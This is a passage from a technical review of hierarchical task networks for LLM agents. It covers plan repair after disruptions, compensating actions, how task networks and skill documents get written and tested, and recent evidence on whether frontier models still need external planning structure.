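The planner therefore starts by revising the smallest part of the tree that might fix the problem, and keeps the rest of the plan unchanged if it can.

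SHOPFixer, another repair planner, records which conditions each part of the plan relies on and which earlier actions supply them. When something changes, it can use these links to find the first method or action whose precondition no longer holds. It can then return directly to the relevant decision, whereas IPyHOPPER backtracks through its choices one by one.

Zaidins and colleagues compared SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER on 70 problems about satellites, Mars rovers and a factory that fills orders. They disrupted the plan for each problem in 50 runs and allowed five minutes per repair. Both planners repaired every satellite plan. On the largest rover and factory problems, SHOPFixer succeeded in every run, while IPyHOPPER succeeded in 36% and 78% of runs respectively. Most of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts. IPyHOPPER was generally faster on easy problems, probably because it didn't spend time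 recording links that a simple repair doesn't need.

### Why a repair must respect the hierarchy

A plan can break the procedure even if the agent can carry out every action in it. Suppose the hotel method uses a conference discount and has the precondition that the traveller is registered for the conference. The organisers cancel the registration before the agent books the room. The hotel's website may still accept the discount code, so the agent can complete every remaining action, but the traveller is no longer entitled to the discount.

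SHOPFixer would detect this because it checks the preconditions of methods that the agent hasn't started yet, as well as those of actions. IPyHOPPER checks only the actions when it simulates the remaining plan, so it would leave the plan unchanged. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, along with some that SHOPFixer can't. If an organisation has written its rules as method preconditions, some of those extra repairs may break the rules.

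Both planners allow the agent to repeat work. Suppose a task's first method consists of actions *a*, *b* and *c*, and *c* becomes impossible after the agent has done *a* and *b*. The agent can then start a second method, consisting of *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′, from the beginning, so that it executes *a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′. This is harmless if the repeated actions are searches, but if *a* and *a*′ both pay a deposit, the traveller pays twice unless a precondition prevents it.

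A third, stricter approach, which Zaidins and colleagues call Rewrite, requires the whole sequence, including the actions already executed, to be one that the methods could have produced from the start. In one satellite problem, an instrument lost its calibration just after the satellite had pointed it at its target. The methods always follow a calibration with an observation, so no valid plan contains two calibrations in a row, and Rewrite found no repair. The other two planners calibrated the instrument again. Recalibrating is better for a satellite, but a bank that must show that its records match an approved procedure might prefer the strict rule.

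### Repairing disrupted trips

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested IPyHOPPER on trips that had lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. They compared it with two language-model approaches. In one, the model extracts the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver builds an itinerary from scratch. In the other, the model edits the existing itinerary.

In 500 cases, the trip lost one booking. No valid repair existed for 125 of these, and the right response was to report that. In another 200 cases, the trip lost two or three bookings at once, but a repair always existed. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The share of arrangements kept is calculated from successful repairs only.

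| Approach | Success, one loss | Arrangements kept | Success, several losses | Arrangements kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New itinerary from scratch | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Model edits the itinerary | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

After a single loss, IPyHOPPER was about as successful as starting again, and it kept far more of the trip. This matters to a traveller who has already told people the dates or who faces a fee for each change. IPyHOPPER also made no model calls, whereas editing used about 23,000 tokens per trip after a single loss. But IPyHOPPER hit its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several losses.

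The test's design partly explains the difference in how much of the original itinerary each planner kept. Yuan and colleagues didn't instruct the constraint solver to preserve the old itinerary, but they had IPyHOPPER look for replacements only for lost bookings. All the disruptions happened before the traveller set out, so the results don't show how well the planners repair a trip already under way.

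### The chosen flight sells out

Suppose a traveller with $600 has the plan that SHOP found earlier, with a connecting flight for $180, a return flight for $200 and a hotel for $180. The agent has paid for the hotel, which is nonrefundable, and has $420 left. When it tries to buy the connecting flight, the airline reports that the flight is full.

The library has two other methods for the outbound flight, a nonstop flight for $300 and an evening connection for $210. Each method requires only enough money for its own ticket, and neither ticket is refundable.

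| Scaffold | What it does | What the traveller has |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Tries to buy the full flight until it reaches its limit | A hotel room and no flights |
| Refinement actor | Buys the nonstop flight because it is the first method that applies, then finds that $120 won't pay for the return | A hotel room and a one-way ticket |
| Repairing planner | Simulates buying the nonstop flight, finds that the return is then unaffordable, and settles on the evening connection | A complete trip for $590 |

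The refinement actor responds sensibly to the failure but spends too much, because its method doesn't account for the return flight. It would avoid the mistake if the nonstop method required $500, enough for both flights, or if the actor called a planner before buying, as RAE can.

The repairing planner avoids the mistake only if its information is correct. If the return fare has risen to $215 since the agent last checked, booking the evening connection will also leave the traveller without enough money to get home. The agent should therefore check both fares again just before it pays. If the evening connection is full as well, the planner will find no repair, but the traveller will still have $420 to use as they choose.

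### Giving the model another way to do the task

ProcLLM behaves much like the fixed list because it keeps assigning a failed task and has no other method to try. Adding alternative methods, a record of which ones have failed, and a limit on attempts at each task could improve this.

If the library has no alternative, the scaffold can ask the model for a new breakdown, much as ChatHTN does. Researchers have tried several versions of this, which differ in how much of the plan the model may change:

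- **ADaPT** breaks only the failed subtask into smaller steps, and continues until the model can carry out each one, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026).
- **SAGE** divides a job into two to five subgoals. When one fails, the model rewrites only the remaining steps of that subgoal, as *SAGE* (2026) explains, and the scaffold keeps the completed steps and the later subgoals.
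- **ReCAP** has the model revise the list of remaining subtasks after each one, whether or not it failed. *ReCAP* (2025) puts the higher-level plan back into the context each time, so the model can see what the remaining subtasks are for.
- **A web agent** in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) first decides whether it can save the existing plan. If so, it continues from the last successful subgoal. If not, it writes a new plan.

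These approaches also need a rule for giving up. *ReAcTree* (2025) builds a tree of subgoals as it works and limits the number of decisions for each one. If the model reaches the limit, it returns a failure to the level above, so a stuck subgoal can't continue indefinitely.

Splitting a task into smaller steps helps when it is too hard for the model, but not when the task is impossible, such as booking a seat on a full flight. The model then has to change another part of the plan, which gets harder when several parts have failed. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, editing with Gemini 3.8 Flash repaired 19 of the 50 trips that had lost a flight, a hotel and an attraction, while IPyHOPPER repaired 41. Yuan and colleagues limited the number of editing attempts, so a different setup might do better.

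### Compensating actions

Sometimes the agent has to undo something before it can continue. Database researchers proposed a way to organise this in 1987, called a saga. They divided a long job into smaller transactions and paired each one with a compensating action that cancels its effect. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, applied the idea to language-model agents. If *T*ᵢ is a transaction and *C*ᵢ its compensating action, then a failure at *T*₄ leads to:

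*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄ fails, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

In SagaLLM's example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, a basic saga cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. Those cancellations are unnecessary if another Cologne hotel has a room, so SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which others. It uses this record to decide what to cancel and replans only the affected part of the trip. It also stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model's context, because the agent must be able to identify a booking to cancel it.

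Compensating for an action may not fully undo it. The airline may charge a fee or refuse a refund, and the cancellation can itself fail. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for assuming that a compensating action exists. In the example of the sold-out flight, the hotel gives no refunds, so cancelling the room would only make things worse.

Someone also has to specify the compensating actions. SagaLLM generates them when it builds the workflow, so they depend on a language model's judgement. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) instead has developers declare in advance how to undo each action. A program logs the agent's actions and, if the job can't be saved, undoes them in reverse order. This avoids relying on the model after something has gone wrong.

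Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint is risky. If the scaffold restores its context to a point before a payment, the agent no longer knows that it has paid and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a security analysis that examined five agent frameworks and demonstrated double payments of this kind. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. That can work for files on the agent's own machine, but it can't restore an airline's records. The scaffold needs a log of outside actions that it never rolls back.

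The evidence for compensation is still limited. Chang and Geng present four worked cases from March 2025 but give no success rates. The cases show why a separate record helps. In one, a driver reached the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had him set out for the airport after the alert, although he had already arrived. *Always-On Agents* found no shared benchmark for comparing recovery methods, so it isn't known whether SagaLLM works better than its alternatives.

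### Handing the job to a person

If no method applies and the agent can't safely undo what it has done, the scaffold should stop and ask a person. To do this, it has to detect that it is stuck, which some models do poorly. Yuan and colleagues included 125 trips whose required hotel was unavailable and which had no valid repair. IPyHOPPER identified all of them as unrepairable. The constraint solver did too when it worked with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it identified only 68% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen 3.8 Flash identified 48% when it edited the itinerary. All these cases involved the same kind of conflict, so the rates may differ for other problems.

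A program can make the decision more reliable by counting attempts and testing preconditions, instead of relying on the model to report that it is stuck. It should also ask the user before the next irreversible action. For the sold-out flight, it should ask while the traveller still has $420, and tell them which flights are full, what the agent has already booked and which bookings they can still cancel.

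## Who writes the task network

If no method covers a task, a person can finish that job by hand, but the scaffold will get stuck on the next such job unless someone adds a method. The method can come from an expert, an existing document, an agent's own experience, or a language model working from a description. These sources differ in how much effort they take and which parts of a method they provide.

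### What the author has to supply

A usable network needs subtasks, an order for them, conditions for using each method, and a test of whether each task is finished. The table compares what each source can supply.

| Source | Subtasks and order | Conditions | Completion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Knows them from doing the job | Knows most of them, but may not think to state them | Can recognise good work, but has to turn that into a test |
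| Model working from a description | Can draft them quickly | Has to guess any that the description leaves out | Has to guess these too |
| Existing document | Usually lists them | Often leaves them vague | Seldom includes them |
| Experience | Appear in successful runs, mixed with unnecessary steps | Have to be worked out from the runs | Must already exist, because the learner has to know which runs succeeded |

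Langley's *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning* reviews programs that learn HTNs from sample solutions. Such a program has to find the hierarchy in each solution, decide which methods are alternatives for the same task, and find the conditions for using each method. Langley calls the conditions the weakest link. A successful run may show an agent booking the flight before the hotel, but not whether the order mattered or whether the same steps would work for a traveller with less money. Programs that reason from a single run tend to learn conditions that are too specific, while those that compare many runs need more data. After two decades of this research, learned networks have not replaced hand-written ones.

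Building a task network from existing documents is harder than it looks, because people write procedures for other people, who fill in the gaps from experience. Schabert and Peters got a large gain from rewriting such procedures, which suggests that the originals leave out a lot.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, describe a proposal by Fine-Morris and colleagues to convert documents into formal methods automatically. The process uses the documents and some background knowledge to produce task breakdowns in semi-structured English, then formalizes them. An expert could correct the English version before a planner uses the result. Xu and Muñoz-Avila suggest that the first methods could come from documents in this way, and that a planner could then improve the set as it works.

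### Networks written by a model

Hsiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a second set of networks for their ProcLLM trials. Agents did better with these than with no network, but the comparison with the hand-written networks was mixed.

ProcLLM's English phrases are easy to write, since a vague phrase may make the task harder but won't stop the program. In a conventional planner, one inconsistent name may prevent an entire file of formal methods from loading.

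Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, tested how well a language model can write a task network. Their software, L2HP, prompts a model to fill in a template describing the actions, tasks and methods. A program extracts these and writes them to a planning file, and a planner then tries to solve the problem. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 problems from PlanBench, once to produce ordinary goal-based files and once to produce HTNs.

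| Stage reached | Goal-based files | HTNs |
|---|---|---|
| The program could extract all the parts | 33% | 40% |
| The planner could load the file | 20% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 18% | 0.75% |

The model followed the template slightly more often for HTNs, so the template wasn't the main difficulty. The large difference came at the next stage, where the planner could load only 30 of the 903 HTNs the program had extracted. One failed because the model used the name "block" for both an object and a type.

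A network can be wrong even when it leads to a plan. In another example, the method for moving a block to the table left out unstacking it first. The planner still found a plan, though probably an incomplete one. Some of the 17 HTNs that led to a plan may therefore have described the wrong problem.

PlanBench was a hard test for HTN writing because it describes actions and goals but contains no hierarchy. The model had to invent the compound tasks and methods, whereas for the goal-based files it mostly had to translate what was already in the text. It also had only one attempt at each problem, without feedback from error messages.

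*A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on 614 problems from the 2023 planning competition, which already came with methods for breaking down the tasks. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B had to produce a plan and show how the tasks broke down into it. It produced 25 correct plans (4%), 18 of them for a single card game, and no correct breakdown.

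These results are mainly of historical interest, because both models have long been superseded and the best models have since caught up with leading planners at finding plans. The tests still show why a single prompt is a poor way to produce a formal network. The model has to invent a hierarchy, keep names consistent and follow an unfamiliar format all at once, and a single mistake can make the file unusable.

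### Writing the network in several passes

A newer tool, htn-creator, splits this work into stages. Jacopin and Takahashi presented it at ICML 2026 in *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*. Htn-creator is a skill, a packaged set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The agent starts from a collection of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models, and must produce an HTN whose actions a program can run with those tools.

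The work resembles what a compiler does when it turns source code into a running program. There are three passes, and the result of each one has to pass a check before the next begins:

1. **Structure.** Write the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the methods that break tasks down into them.
2. **Data flow.** Specify which results each step needs from earlier steps.
3. **Binding.** Connect each action to the tool that carries it out.

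For the trip, the structure pass would put the hotel after the outbound flight. The data-flow pass would record that the hotel search needs the flight's arrival date, and the binding pass would connect the search to a particular booking tool. Jacopin and Takahashi separate the passes because models mix up structure and data flow when they write everything at once. Models especially have trouble with placeholders for earlier results, which look like ordinary Python text but have a different meaning when the plan runs.

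On a test case about a biology robot, the output of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku passed 100% of the quality checks with the latest version of the skill and about 48% without any skill. The runs with the skill also used fewer tokens. Haiku, the smaller model, followed the three passes less consistently, but its final output was just as good.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test case with three runs per configuration. The checks measure the quality of the network, not whether an agent completes more jobs with it. Part of the improvement may come from knowledge in the skill's instructions, such as how the placeholders work, rather than from the separate passes.

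### Learning a method from a checked answer

ChatHTN, the planner that queries ChatGPT for steps when its methods fail, doesn't store the answers. If five packages need the same kind of delivery, it may have to query ChatGPT five times. Xu and Muñoz-Avila extended it to turn each successful answer into a method. This saves money and time. A query takes several seconds, while applying a method takes less than a microsecond.

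The answer names one package, one truck and two places, so storing it word for word wouldn't help much. The learner replaces these names with variables so that the method can apply to any package and truck. It then has to work out when the steps will succeed.

It does this by goal regression, which works backwards from the task's intended effect and asks at each action what must have been true beforehand. Suppose that *g* is the set of facts needed after action *a*. The standard rule for what is needed before it is:

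Reg(*g*, *a*) = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*), provided that del(*a*) ∩ *g* = ∅

The action supplies the facts in add(*a*), so they don't need to be true beforehand, but its own preconditions do. The final clause requires that the action doesn't delete anything in *g*. (This assumes that no action both adds and deletes the same fact.)

Suppose that the task is to get a package from a depot to an airport in the same city, and ChatGPT answers with three actions: load the package, drive to the airport, unload the package. The simulation confirms that the package ends up at the airport. The learner starts from that effect and takes the actions in reverse:

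| Action | Needed after it | Deleted by it | Needed before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload at the airport | Package at airport | Package in truck | Truck at airport; package in truck |
| Drive from depot to airport | Truck at airport; package in truck | Truck at depot | Truck at depot; package in truck; both places in the same city |
| Load at the depot | Truck at depot; package in truck; both places in the same city | Package at depot | Truck at depot; package at depot; both places in the same city |

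None of the deleted facts appears among those needed after the same action, so every step satisfies the rule. With variables in place of names, the learned method is:

- **Task:** move a package to a destination by truck.
- **Precondition:** the package and a truck are in the same place, and the destination is in the same city.
- **Subtasks:** load the package, drive to the destination, unload the package.

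ChatGPT supplied the steps and their order, while the condition about cities came from the description of driving. So the learned method won't send a truck from Boston to Chicago, even though nothing in the original delivery suggested that this would be a problem.

The clause about deletions matters when the steps are in the wrong order. Suppose ChatGPT had the truck drive to the airport first and then load the package at the depot. The clause makes regression stop at the drive, which deletes "truck at depot" although the next action needs it. Without the clause, regression would give the same precondition as before, and the learner would store a method that can't work.

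The paper's formula omits this clause. This is harmless in the original example, because ChatHTN learns only from sequences that have passed its simulation, and such a sequence can't delete something a later step depends on. But in a new problem, two variables could stand for the same object, a case the original run may never have tested. ChatHTN still puts a verifier after the learned method, so it would reject a plan that failed to achieve the task.

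### What the learner can and can't do

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested the learner with GPT-4 Turbo on package delivery and drone search and rescue. They wrote a complete library for each domain, removed one method at a time, and ran 10 randomly generated problems three times each. Each delivery problem had five packages and needed a plan of roughly 50 to 80 actions. In the rescue problems, the drone had to find and rescue five survivors.

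The learner consistently reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT and solved at least as many problems as the original planner, sometimes more. Each query gives ChatGPT another chance to make a mistake, so a planner that reuses one checked answer for all five packages avoids four of those chances.

Both versions did badly when the method for the whole job was missing, because ChatGPT then had to write the entire plan. The learner can't help in this case because it needs one correct answer to learn from.

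The experiment measures reuse only within a single problem, because Xu and Muñoz-Avila deleted the learned methods after each problem. A library that kept growing might save more queries, but it could also become slow to search. Langley warns that learning can reduce the number of plans a planner considers and still make planning slower, because the planner has more methods to check.

The learner also can't produce recursive methods, in which a task appears among its own subtasks. A person would write "rescue one survivor, then check for survivors again", which works for any number of people. ChatGPT answers with a flat list of actions, so if the list is for a place with two survivors, the learner stores a method for rescuing exactly two. A place with three survivors needs another query and another method. Xu and Muñoz-Avila hope to fix this by letting ChatGPT use compound tasks in its answers,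 or by looking for repeated patterns in the list.

People still write the action descriptions here, and they also write the intended effect of each task, which serves as its completion test. Without the effect, the learner could not tell a good answer from a bad one and would have nothing to work backwards from.

### Evidence from written skills

Much of the recent evidence on who should write procedures comes from studies of skills, which are advisory documents rather than HTNs. The agent sees a skill's name and short description, decides whether to open it, and may depart from it. No program controls the order of the steps or checks that each is finished. Results for skills are therefore evidence about who writes good procedures, but not about how well an enforced network would work.

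Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks, from analysing hedge-fund filings to scheduling a factory. Test programs scored the results. Curated skills, which came from public collections or from contributors' own expertise, raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and scaffold from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills before attempting the task:

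| Agent and model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while self-written ones cost 8.1 to 11.5 points.

A task on flood risk shows what expertise can add. Agents without a skill tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The curated skill named the method that the US Geological Survey uses and the exact functions for calculating it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

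These gains are probably larger than a typical skill would give, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter of their quality scale and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Even among the 87 tasks they kept, 13 had slightly lower pass rates with curated skills. In some cases the skill led the agent to follow a complicated procedure when a simple one would have worked. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of 54 runs, so some of the losses may be chance.

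More detail didn't reliably help either. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, but those with four or more gained only 10. The tasks with the longest documentation gained almost nothing, though there were only five of them.

### Why self-written skills did badly

Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs with unusually large differences between conditions and found that the explanation was more complicated than the models not knowing enough to write good instructions.

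In 10 of the 12 runs examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills. But unopened skills should have little effect on performance, so this doesn't explain why those two agents scored more than 11 points lower with them available.

In the Claude Code runs, the model wrote the skills and then solved the task within the same trial, and writing the skills sometimes used up the time. On one task, the model produced a correct file while writing the skills, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task yet. The trial ended before it delivered an answer. This failure came from the procedure and is weak evidence about the quality of the skills.

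In other skills, the model presented mistakes as fact. For a task about a 3D scan, it wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The agent ran the script without checking it and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. However, the researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the model's interpretation was more reasonable than its score suggested.

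The self-written condition therefore measures a whole process in which a model writes instructions, another session has to find them, and nobody tests them first. The writing itself looks better in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026), which put the skill directly into the prompt so that the model couldn't miss it. On workplace tasks that a model answers in a single call without tools, model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones. On data-science tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 solved 42% without a skill, 47% with a handcrafted skill and 55% with a model-written one.

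The better kind of skill produced modest average gains across all the tasks, from 0.4 to 5.3 points depending on the model. Even so, a model can clearly write useful instructions. The poor SkillsBench results must be partly due to how the agents wrote, found and used the instructions.

### Testing skills before use

Two newer systems try out each skill and revise it before the final test. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents attempt a practice version of the task with four different strategies. A model compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and writes a skill from the differences. Fresh agents then use the skill, which can reveal that an instruction is unclear or that the agents never open the skill file. A separate session checks that the skill doesn't simply contain the answers to the practice task.

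With Claude Opus 4.6, these skills reached 56.8% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 43.6% for human-written skills and 29.9% for none.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, go a step further. For each task, an optimising agent does the following:

1. It studies the record of an attempt with the current skill and works out why it failed.
2. It writes one or two revised skills. For each, it predicts what will improve and states what result would prove it wrong.
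3. It runs the revised skills and reads their scores.
4. A separate reviewer rejects any revision that makes no real change, is unusable, or never gets opened.
5. The optimising agent chooses which version to continue from, or stops. It can create at most four revisions.

The optimising agent's own instructions are also a skill. Tao and colleagues first use the same procedure to improve these, on a small set of tasks from different fields. The table shows pass rates on the 83 tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in every role:

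| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written, without testing | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original optimising instructions | 55.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The repeatedly tested skills beat the human-written ones by 4.3 points. They also led by 5.3 points with a different model and by 3.6 with a different scaffold. All three comparisons use the same 83 tasks, so the result could still change on other tasks. SkillEvolver beat human-written skills by 13 points in its original tests but trailed them by 2 points here, with a different model and scaffold.

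The comparison with people is also uneven. The optimising agent practises on a variant of each task, and its instructions allow it to read the practice task's tests and reference solution. The human authors wrote their skills for a whole class of problems, without reference to the particular task. A skill tuned to one kind of task should have an advantage when the final test is a close variant.

Testing isn't cheap either. Each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens, although the provider could charge less for most of them because it had already processed them. This may be worthwhile for a job an agent does every day, but not for a single trip.

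### Expertise, precision or testing

Testing looks like the main difference between skills written by the same model. With GPT-6 Luna, untested self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 2.6 points, while Skill∞, which tests its skills, raised it by 15.2. But testing also gave the model new information. In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and every run with the starting skill failed. The optimising agent found, in the program that had generated the correct answers, the rule for grouping the parts. It put the rule into a script, and every run then passed.

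The test revealed the mistake, but someone who knew the task had written the program containing the solution. Neither SkillEvolver nor Skill∞ separates the benefit of repeated testing from the benefit of seeing worked answers. A developer who has tests but no reference solutions might therefore see smaller gains.

Human-written skills beat Skill∞ by 17 points in cybersecurity, 11 in finance and 10 in natural science. Skill∞ was far ahead in mathematics and software engineering, where a model may already know the methods and mainly need to find out what went wrong. Each field had only 5 to 14 tasks, so these differences are rough estimates.

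Precision also helps, especially in the form of code. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tested eight models on financial tasks such as building a portfolio. Human-written packages of documents and tools raised the average score by 16.2 points, while documents the models wrote themselves raised it by 0.5. On their own, the human-written documents added 5.6 points and the tools added 19.5. One reason is that models make small errors when they copy large sets of numbers, while a script can pass them along exactly. The researchers wrote the packages specifically for these tasks, so other tools may help less.

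Much of a skill's value may therefore lie in its scripts, which a task network could also use as primitive tasks. But a precise script can still be wrong, as the conversion from millimetres was. An expert's procedure needs testing for the same reason. Lu and colleagues' agent was much less successful with an expert's untested graph than with no graph.

The practice cases also need variety. When Belikova and colleagues used project managers' tasks to refine a skill for handling PDF files, scores on such tasks rose by 11.7 points. Refining it on data scientists' tasks raised scores on those by 6.2 points. Using either group's version for the other group lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The method for rescuing exactly two survivors is similarly narrow, since it fits little beyond the case it came from.

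Whoever writes a task network has to write a test for the whole job as well as for its parts. Bek and colleagues joined their financial tasks into a nine-stage job in which an agent had to build a portfolio that followed a client's rules. The portfolios were close to optimal and every stage passed its checks, but none of the 33 final portfolios followed the rules.

For the trip, it would be sensible to have a model draft the subtasks and their order, and someone who books travel write the conditions and completion tests. The developer could then run the network on a range of past requests, including some that are impossible, and have the model revise the parts that fail. This is an inference from work on skills, since none of these experiments tested such a process on an enforced HTN. Testing is probably more important for an enforced network, because an agent can't depart from it as it can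 from a bad skill.

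## Whether stronger models still need an external task network

The case for putting a task network around a language model has three premises:

1. Language models can't reliably order the steps of a long task or keep track of them.
2. An external network does both, so an agent that follows one succeeds more often.
3. The extra successes are worth more than it costs to write the network and have the agent follow it.

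Most HTN trials used models from 2025 or earlier. If the first premise is no longer true, the gains in those trials may not carry over to current agents.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2024, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves or reliably check their own plans. In their view, a model that appears to plan is mostly recalling text that resembles the answer. Some of the evidence came from problems in which random strings replaced familiar names. The models of the time could solve almost none of these problems.

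Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, which uses the model as a source of ideas:

1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. A set of critics outside the model tests the plan. Some are exact programs, such as a plan validator, and others judge matters like style.
3. If a critic objects, the program puts the objection in the model's context, and the model proposes another plan.
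4. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan or the program reaches its limit.

A plan that passes LLM-Modulo's critics is correct to the extent that the critics are, as with ChatHTN's verifiers. Unlike ChatHTN, though, LLM-Modulo has the model write the whole plan.

This position was still common a year later. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the classical planner Fast Downward and recommended combining the two to get consistent performance.

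### Planning scores since then

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* tested models on 360 new problems from eight planning domains. Each model received a formal description of the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had to write out the full plan without tools. The blocks-world problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, the source of many of the earlier negative results. The table shows how many problems each model or planner solved.

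| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random strings for names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

The models still solved fewer problems with random strings, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. On the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total.

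Gemini 3.1 Pro also often solved blocks-world problems by moving every block to the table and then building the goal. ProcLLM's hand-written network gave its models the same strategy. A network that adds only this strategy would probably do little for a model that already uses it.

The results vary by domain, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting and using spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On problems about Mars rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners also run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips.

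These scores refute the claim that language models can't put steps in order. They are weaker evidence that models can keep track of a long job, because the model was given every relevant fact at the start and nothing changed while it worked. An agent booking a trip has to find the facts through tools, some of which fail. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. So Kambhampati's claim that something outside the model should check the plan has held up better than his claim about planning.

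### How long a task agents can finish

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures how well agents handle longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert would take, so the horizon reflects task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

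Horizons have grown quickly. At the start of 2026, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. By then GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

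The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate of growth barely changed. Even if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is two days instead of five, it is hard to argue that current models lose track of every long job.

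But a 50% success rate is far too low for most businesses. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a half-life of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. If the hazard declines as a task goes on, as Ord now thinks likely, the 99% tasks would have to be even shorter. So a network might still make a strong agent more reliable, even on jobs well within its horizon.

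The agents in these tests did use a scaffold. METR gives each model tools and a program that manages its loop, and adjusts that program on a small set of practice tasks. The programs it chooses from include a basic agent loop and commercial coding tools such as Claude Code. The horizons therefore measure what a model can do with a general-purpose scaffold and no task network written for the job.

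### Real work and open-ended work

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Agents do worse on the jobs that employees give them. OpenAI reports that, without human help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did much better at checking on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

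*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated horizon for the best models at 80% success was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, which would be about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the longer horizon was converted from a general index of capability, not measured by METR. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the short ones were, no agent could succeed on 80% of them.

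Part of the gap may come from context. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new hire or contractor, with all the necessary information in the instructions. Employees know things their instructions leave out, such as which dataset is unreliable. A task network can record some of this knowledge, but a page of notes can too.

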